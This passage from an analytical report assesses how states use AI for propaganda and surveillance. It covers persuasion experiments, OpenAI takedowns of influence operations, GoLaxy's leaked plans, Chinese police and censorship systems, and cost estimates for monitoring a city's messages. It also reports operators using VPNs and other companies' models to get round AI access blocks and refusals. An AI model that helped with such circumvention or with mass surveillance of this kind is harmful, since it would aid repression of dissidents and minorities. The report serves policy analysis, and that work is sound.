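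The saving looks larger compared with older operations that wrote their own material. During the 2016 American election, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months. At $15 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per article, a model could write all 22,889 articles for about $340.

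The site's greatest success, however, came from invented stories and had little to do with how many articles it published. It helped spread more than a dozen of these stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one that falsely claimed President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

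### Persuasion in a paid conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well language models change people's minds. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

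The average setup moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much different changes added.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A version of GPT-4o with newer post-training but about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
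| Tailoring the argument to the participant | 0.4 |

These figures suggest that a state's models would be about 1.6 points less persuasive if export controls left its developers with a tenth of the compute that American companies have. A better prompt could more than make up for that. Among models that companies had finished training themselves, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

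Even an open Llama model with only 8 billion parameters became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the researchers used a second model to choose its replies. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's API, so in 2025 the method still depended on an American company. By late 2026 a state could probably have built the same system from an open-weight model, since the best of these were much stronger than GPT-4o.

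The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information, some of which was wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a Llama model to invent information produced more false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

Later models have beaten skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so the effect extends beyond survey answers.

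The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of its advantage therefore comes from supplying a lot of information quickly. Smaller models can also do this, though more of their information may be wrong.

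But these participants had agreed to take part for money. In the 2025 experiments they had to exchange at least two messages with the model, and most stayed much longer, for an average of nine minutes. A propagandist has to get the attention of people who are looking at something else and who will also hear from the other side. The 2025 study identifies attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside a survey.

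GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, but most propaganda is something people read. Its effect also faded, with between 36% and 42% remaining a month later.

A simple formula shows how much attention matters. The average change in a population's opinion is roughly

$$\Delta = r \times e \times d$$

where $r$ is the share of people who have the conversation, $e$ its immediate effect in points and $d$ the fraction that lasts. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of a country's adults to talk to its bots, moves them by 10 points and keeps 40% of the effect. Average opinion then shifts by 0.04 points. A model trained with ten times the compute would raise this to about 0.046, while finding twice as many people to talk to would raise it to 0.08. Even a shift that small might matter in an extremely close election, but the campaign would do better to spend its money on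 finding an audience.

### How propaganda finds an audience

Most of the public evidence on how far these campaigns spread comes from OpenAI, which investigates people who use ChatGPT for covert propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The table adds a third operation from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). The ratings for the first two come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

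| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | How it sought an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, in Latin America | Reports to superiors | Fake leaks, hoaxes, a front research centre | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | About a dozen real online outlets | 4 |
| Russian "International Burke Institute" | Posts promoting its website | Social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
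| Iranian comments | Writing comments in batches | Social media | 2 |

The Russian group in Latin America hired local people to do research for its front organisation, apparently without telling them who they worked for. It also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The denials show that the claims worried officials, but they don't show how many people believed them.

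For the hoax that earned the highest rating, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The hoax was simple, requiring a plausible email and a good understanding of old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are a poor measure of their success.

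AI mattered more to the Iranians. They invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, some in outlets with substantial audiences. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English authentic enough for these outlets. Here, cheaper and better writing did help propaganda reach people, because it got past editors. The same group's comments on social media attracted few likes, views or replies.

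OpenAI has exposed about 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and found that those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. None of the five operations in its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above 2. Later operations scored much higher, but OpenAI wrote that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a minor tool and can see only what people do with it, but its account is credible on this point because reporters independently found the Peruvian event and the Iranian articles.

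Propagandists can be careless even when they have a good AI model. The operators of the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, had access to ChatGPT. In a sample of 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website, OpenAI found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, a mistake ChatGPT could easily have corrected.

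### What GoLaxy claimed and what it did

The most alarming plans for AI propaganda come from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University made public nearly 400 pages of the company's leaked internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents* in September 2025.

GoLaxy publicly advertises that it gathers data and analyses public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In the leaked papers, it claims that it can also change public opinion for the government using a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The system is meant to collect people's social media posts, use them to build psychological profiles, and create fake personas tailored to each target. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that DeepSeek's model runs these personas, and that GoLaxy kept dossiers on 2,000 American public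 figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

Goldstein and Benson wrote in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025) that GoLaxy was already carrying out such operations. Defense One (2025) reported that they also concluded the company had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of it. GoLaxy does have links to the state, since a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. In *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson (2026) writes more cautiously that GoLaxy "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military bodies.

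GoLaxy denied the allegations. After the New York Times asked it for comment, the researchers saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide something about its clients, but they don't show whether its product works.

The dossiers are good evidence that GoLaxy collected information about Americans, but not that a fake persona ever contacted any of them. The Record's account doesn't mention outsiders finding a persona on a social network and tracing it to the company, and it gives no audience figures for Hong Kong or Taiwan. A company trying to win government contracts also has reason to exaggerate what its software can do.

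The 2025 persuasion experiments also give some reason to doubt GoLaxy's main selling point, because tailoring an argument to the individual never added more than one point to its effect. But those experiments tailored arguments to a participant's stated views and basic details, such as age and party, in a single short conversation. They didn't test a fake friend who had read years of someone's posts and talked to them for months.

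### Networks of fake accounts in 2026

AI agents can run a propaganda network by themselves in a simulation. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Southern California with 50 agents on an imitation of the social network X. Ten had instructions to promote an invented candidate, and they coordinated without human direction. A version with 500 agents produced consistent results. The ordinary users in the simulation were also AI agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would notice or care.

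There is much less evidence from real networks. In August 2026 X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them used AI-generated content, including cartoons, in posts attacking American data centres, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026). TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X did not explain who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the others were doing.

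OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar Chinese campaign. Its operators asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to accounts and interact with other users automatically, which is a step towards a network that runs itself. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls X, have a stake in this subject because they need new data centres and benefit if opposition to those centres looks foreign.

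The typical volume of posts from pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, while the number of active accounts stayed about the same, according to a study reported by the Odessa Journal. If AI were flooding social media with propaganda, these known networks should be posting more. *More Sophistication, Less Slop* by Two Six Technologies, which appears to be the same study, singles out a small group of accounts. In 2026, 72% of this group's posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the fake accounts as a whole. Either AI or people could be writing those posts. The software used to find the accounts misses about one fake in six, and it may miss the most convincing ones more often.

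Outsiders could once check such claims. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms often gave independent researchers data on the accounts they removed. Her former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Without that data, a well-run AI network could be operating unnoticed, and a company could describe an ordinary spam network as a foreign plot.

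### Whether chip or access controls could help

None of the operations described here clearly needed a frontier model. DC Weekly used a model that was already old, and GoLaxy reportedly used DeepSeek's open-weight model. Even if answers from American models helped train DeepSeek's model, an older one would probably have been good enough.

Chip controls can do little to limit text disinformation, because generating text takes little computing power. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10^18 operations to write a million comments of 100 tokens each. One H100 chip running at a quarter of its top speed could do that in less than two hours, and at a tenth of that speed it would finish within a day.

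Frontier models raise bigger concerns than comment-writing. A model posing as a friend has to stay consistent and believable for months, and the strongest models are better at long, complicated work. Fluency could also matter. The persuasion experiments were in English, which even small models write well, but a state targeting speakers of a language with little training text might need a much better model to avoid mistakes like "Svetofor".

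A fake recording of a minister could do damage before anyone denies it. Convincing video takes more computing power to make than text, but a state can get it from a commercial service. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made its videos with other companies' AI tools, so restricting one developer's models would not have stopped it.

A state could also build a chatbot that people choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a government that could slant a popular one would already have an audience. Because people are more likely to choose a chatbot that works well, frontier ability could increase the state's reach. Copying a frontier model might too, if it made the chatbot better. I think this is the strongest argument for controls, although none of the operations above worked this way.

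For the others, distribution remains the main obstacle. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in 2024 that propagandists could generate content but would struggle without a credible way to reach an audience (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranian articles are the best evidence that AI can help with distribution. Even in that case, editors checking that new contributors were real people would probably have stopped more of the articles than limits on chips would have.

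Access controls have a mixed record. OpenAI doesn't allow people in Russia to use ChatGPT, but the Russian operators used VPNs to hide their location. Refusals can help a little. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister for a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that such operators may use several companies' models at different stages of their work, so if one company's model refuses, they may just use another's.

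As with hackers, a stricter block could keep the company from seeing what propagandists are doing. The Russians in Latin America gave themselves away partly by asking ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors.

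## Surveillance and censorship with AI

A government can monitor people without their noticing, whereas propaganda works only if people pay attention to it. The Chinese state is well placed to conduct surveillance because it has cameras in public places across the country and its laws require internet companies to police their users. Anthropic has warned that distilled models could help authoritarian governments carry out mass surveillance. How much distillation would help them depends on which surveillance tasks need a language model and how capable that model has to be.

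### Face recognition came first

China's police built most of their surveillance system before useful chatbots existed. Skynet, the national camera network, dates from 2011. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how police spent the 2010s buying face-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases. Software that reads number plates is even older. By 2020, a system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and police had arrested him within 17 minutes. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police tracked down and visited people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Phone data probably helped, since face recognition works badly on masked faces.

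The best evidence that AI surveillance strengthens a government comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts, and identifies those that police and other security agencies awarded to face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

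It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest and which the police can't control. They estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally produce, given what was happening elsewhere in China, and checked whether it produced less where police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

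$$U = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (W \times A)$$

where $U$ is unrest, $W$ is how far the weather favours it and $A$ is the stock of face-recognition contracts from earlier quarters. The effect of the weather, $\beta_2$, was about 0.92, and $\beta_3$ was about −0.23. A stock one standard deviation larger therefore cut the weather's effect by a quarter. Where police had bought cameras as well, the reduction was at least half. AI that other public bodies had bought, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

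Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases were not random, and the estimate of $\beta_3$ is fairly imprecise. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

These data on face recognition end in 2020, so they don't show the effects of language models. Face recognition makes it riskier to join a crowd, whereas software that reads messages might stop the crowd from forming, or might just lead people to talk somewhere else. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. That finding could still carry over, because language models could do some of that desk work.

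### What language models add

A large camera network produces far more information than police can use. Somebody has to connect a sighting on one street with a train ticket, a phone record and an old police file, then write a summary for an officer. Somebody also has to read what people post online. Older software could search for banned words, but it was poor at recognizing jokes and euphemisms. Language models can do all these tasks, though not always well.

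Chinese officials adopted DeepSeek's models quickly, or at least said they had. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Hangzhou added the model to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan County, in the north-west, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. The prison administration in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments.

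The software can also put pressure on officials. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system trained on more than 200,000 legal documents, and added DeepSeek to it in March 2025. If the system recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and get approval.

Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and their suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and they judge that city brains are at an early stage of using generative AI. An announcement made a month after R1 came out may have referred to little more than a chatbot on an office computer. But interest has lasted, and in September 2026 Hong Kong announced plans for its own AI-powered City Brain, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

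Surveillance matters most to Beijing in its border regions, where many people don't write in Chinese. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, based on more than 300,000 procurement records. Yet DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because developers have few customers who use these languages.

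The state is paying to fill that gap. Since 2023 a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing has been developing models in all four languages, and it intends to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that analyses text, pictures and video. In September 2025 China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers. That year companies were still advertising for human censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, so the software evidently couldn't do the job alone.

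The Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the middle of 2026, will increase demand for AI surveillance and censorship. It forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad, but question the common assumption that the necessary tools already exist.

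### What Chinese users asked of American models

OpenAI has banned several groups of users, probably in China, who wanted help with surveillance. The table draws on OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), and on the February 2026 report describing ChatGPT's refusal to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

| Reported | The project | What the user asked ChatGPT for |
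|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "Qianyue", a tool to find online calls for protests about human rights in China | Sales pitches and help with code |
| October 2025 | A "probe" to search six social media sites for political, ethnic and religious content | Promotional material and project plans |
| October 2025 | A system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs | A written proposal |
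| February 2026 | "Cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad | Editing of progress reports |
| June 2026 | A system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings | A design, for which it got only general advice on storing data |

ChatGPT did not do the monitoring in any of these cases. Qianyue's code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The user in the February 2026 case, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, described operations that ran AI models locally. CyberScoop reports that these models included DeepSeek. The operations still needed at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

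OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used Qianyue, the probe or the Uyghur warning system. Qianyue's promoters claimed that its findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but this comes from a sales pitch. OpenAI uses such cases to argue for what it calls "democratic AI", so it benefits from publicising them. The detail about Llama is more credible because it doesn't help that argument. It suggests that closing the accounts deprived the operators of help with editing and programming, but left them with the model they used for surveillance.

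Police technology also uses distillation, mostly from Chinese models. Cheung describes how engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilled large security models into versions small enough to run on the processors inside street cameras. The cameras can pick out individual faces in a crowd in poor light. Cheung points out that the Chinese models distilled in such projects may themselves have learned from American models, but that would hardly matter for recognising faces.

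Cheung found one clearer link to an American model. Researchers at the North University of China, which began as a weapons-engineering school, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it for social media monitoring and content moderation. This is good evidence that Claude can supply training material for such a tool, but he does not report that anyone has adopted it.

### Training a model to censor

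A Chinese national standard issued in 2025 requires chatbot developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and fewer than 5% of acceptable ones, such as questions about culture or history. A companion set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

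These rules may explain why DeepSeek asked Claude for what Anthropic calls "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. A model that refused every political question would fail the second part of the test, so a developer needs many examples of harmless responses to sensitive questions. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted the alternatives for training, which is plausible, but didn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges asked for them. DeepSeek could also have had its own V3 model write similar examples, so Claude probably made the censorship only a little smoother and cheaper.

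Ryan and colleagues tested how Chinese models handle sensitive images. They used 200 images, 160 of them on twelve subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, Taiwan and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They made each request three times, and ran two of the Chinese models on both the developer's service and an American company's servers.

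| Model | Where it ran | Sensitive images it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba's service | Under 30% |
| Qwen3 VL | American host | 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese, 65% in traditional |
| GLM 4.5V | Z.AI's service | None on party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other subjects |
| GLM 4.5V | American host | Nearly all |
| Ernie, DeepSeek VL2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Various | Nearly all |

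Most of the refusals therefore came from filters on the developers' servers, which don't affect people who download the weights and run them elsewhere. Some of Qwen's censorship remained on the American host, so Alibaba had probably trained it into the model. Alibaba's filter was also crude, blocking 15% of the requests about a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

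Answers could still be slanted. The researchers showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London. When they asked about it in English, the answer mentioned China's persecution of the group, but when they asked in simplified Chinese, it told the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults". American models also withheld some information. GPT-5 did not name Hu Jintao, China's former president, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. The DeepSeek model was so small that the researchers could not tell whether it was censored or lacked the relevant knowledge. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the study, but the institute published the models' answers, so others can check them.

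Censoring what users post is a much bigger job than censoring a chatbot. Chinese platforms have to do it at their own expense, which has created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell screening software to smaller companies. The software checks text, images and video within seconds and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. In a sample of 100 job advertisements for these reviewers, the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Employers wanted "political acumen" and expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them.

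### Exports and Western suppliers

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. Repression at home seems to have helped the industry sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a company that won its first police contract after a period of unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. It also released about ten more software products over the next two years, including commercial ones. They counted only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies, but their count relied on news reports and press releases, so it will miss secret sales.

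China has never been the only supplier of surveillance technology. Recorded deals include Huawei's "safe city" system in Laos, equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police. Ryan and colleagues write that China's own surveillance system "benefited enormously" from the early help of Western technology companies, which they call naive or negligent.

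The spread of language models could be harder to trace. The laboratory at Minzu University also wants to monitor opinion in countries that are part of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and a model that can read Uyghur posts from Xinjiang can read their posts too. A foreign police force could download an open-weight model, but it would still need separate access to people's messages.

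### The cost of reading a city's messages

A rough estimate shows how much language models change the cost of reviewing messages. Suppose a city has 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day, and each message takes 40 tokens, including a share of the instructions and a one-word verdict. The model would have to process 20 billion tokens a day. The table uses illustrative prices of $0.10 per million tokens for a small model and $5 for a frontier one. It assumes that human reviewers earn $630 a month, the middle of the advertised range, and each read 5,000 messages a day without days off.

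| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $2,000 | $730,000 |
| Frontier model | $100,000 | $36.5 million |
| 100,000 human reviewers | $2.1 million | $760 million |

On these assumptions, using a small model to do the reading costs about a thousandth as much as paying people. This supports Anthropic's argument that AI removes a limit on repression by replacing the people who did the watching, but not the argument that chip controls can keep that limit in place. An 8-billion-parameter model, the size named in Qianyue's code, would need only about 15 H100 chips to keep up with the city. About 2,100 could do the same for all 1.4 billion people in China, which legally imported about a million weaker Nvidia chips in 2024 alone.

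The small model would make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, the state would need 100 reviewers to check 500,000 false alarms a day. A frontier model that made a tenth as many mistakes would require 90 fewer reviewers, saving about $680,000 a year, but would cost an extra $36 million. It would make more sense for the small model to read everything and the stronger one to reread only the flagged messages, for about $100 a day. The state wouldn't need an American account for this, because it could use one of the best Chinese open-weight models.

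Analysing video takes far more computing. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 cameras connected to its City Brain by 2021. If the same small model processed one image a second from each camera, at an assumed 250 tokens per image, Pudong alone would need about 4,600 H100s. A shortage of chips could make this kind of surveillance too expensive to use everywhere. Face recognition needs much less computing, and shrinking models to fit inside the cameras, as China Electronics Technology Group has done, reduces the computing done in data centres.

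Access to frontier models should matter most for difficult investigations of a few people, such as piecing together a dissident's contacts from years of records in several languages. A stronger model would miss less information and make fewer things up. American models might also help Chinese developers with languages that get little commercial attention in China, though the known Uyghur and Tibetan projects rely on state laboratories. If copying gives Chinese models these skills sooner, it makes the police more effective against people they already target.

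A police force may not need very accurate AI. In Xinjiang, early versions of the software that flagged Uyghurs for investigation wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. Mei (2026) suggests in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that relying on AI might create new vulnerabilities for the Chinese Communist Party even as it removes old ones. A system that keeps accusing loyal citizens could be one of them. But the people it wrongly accuses bear most of the harm, so the state has less reason to wait for a better model.
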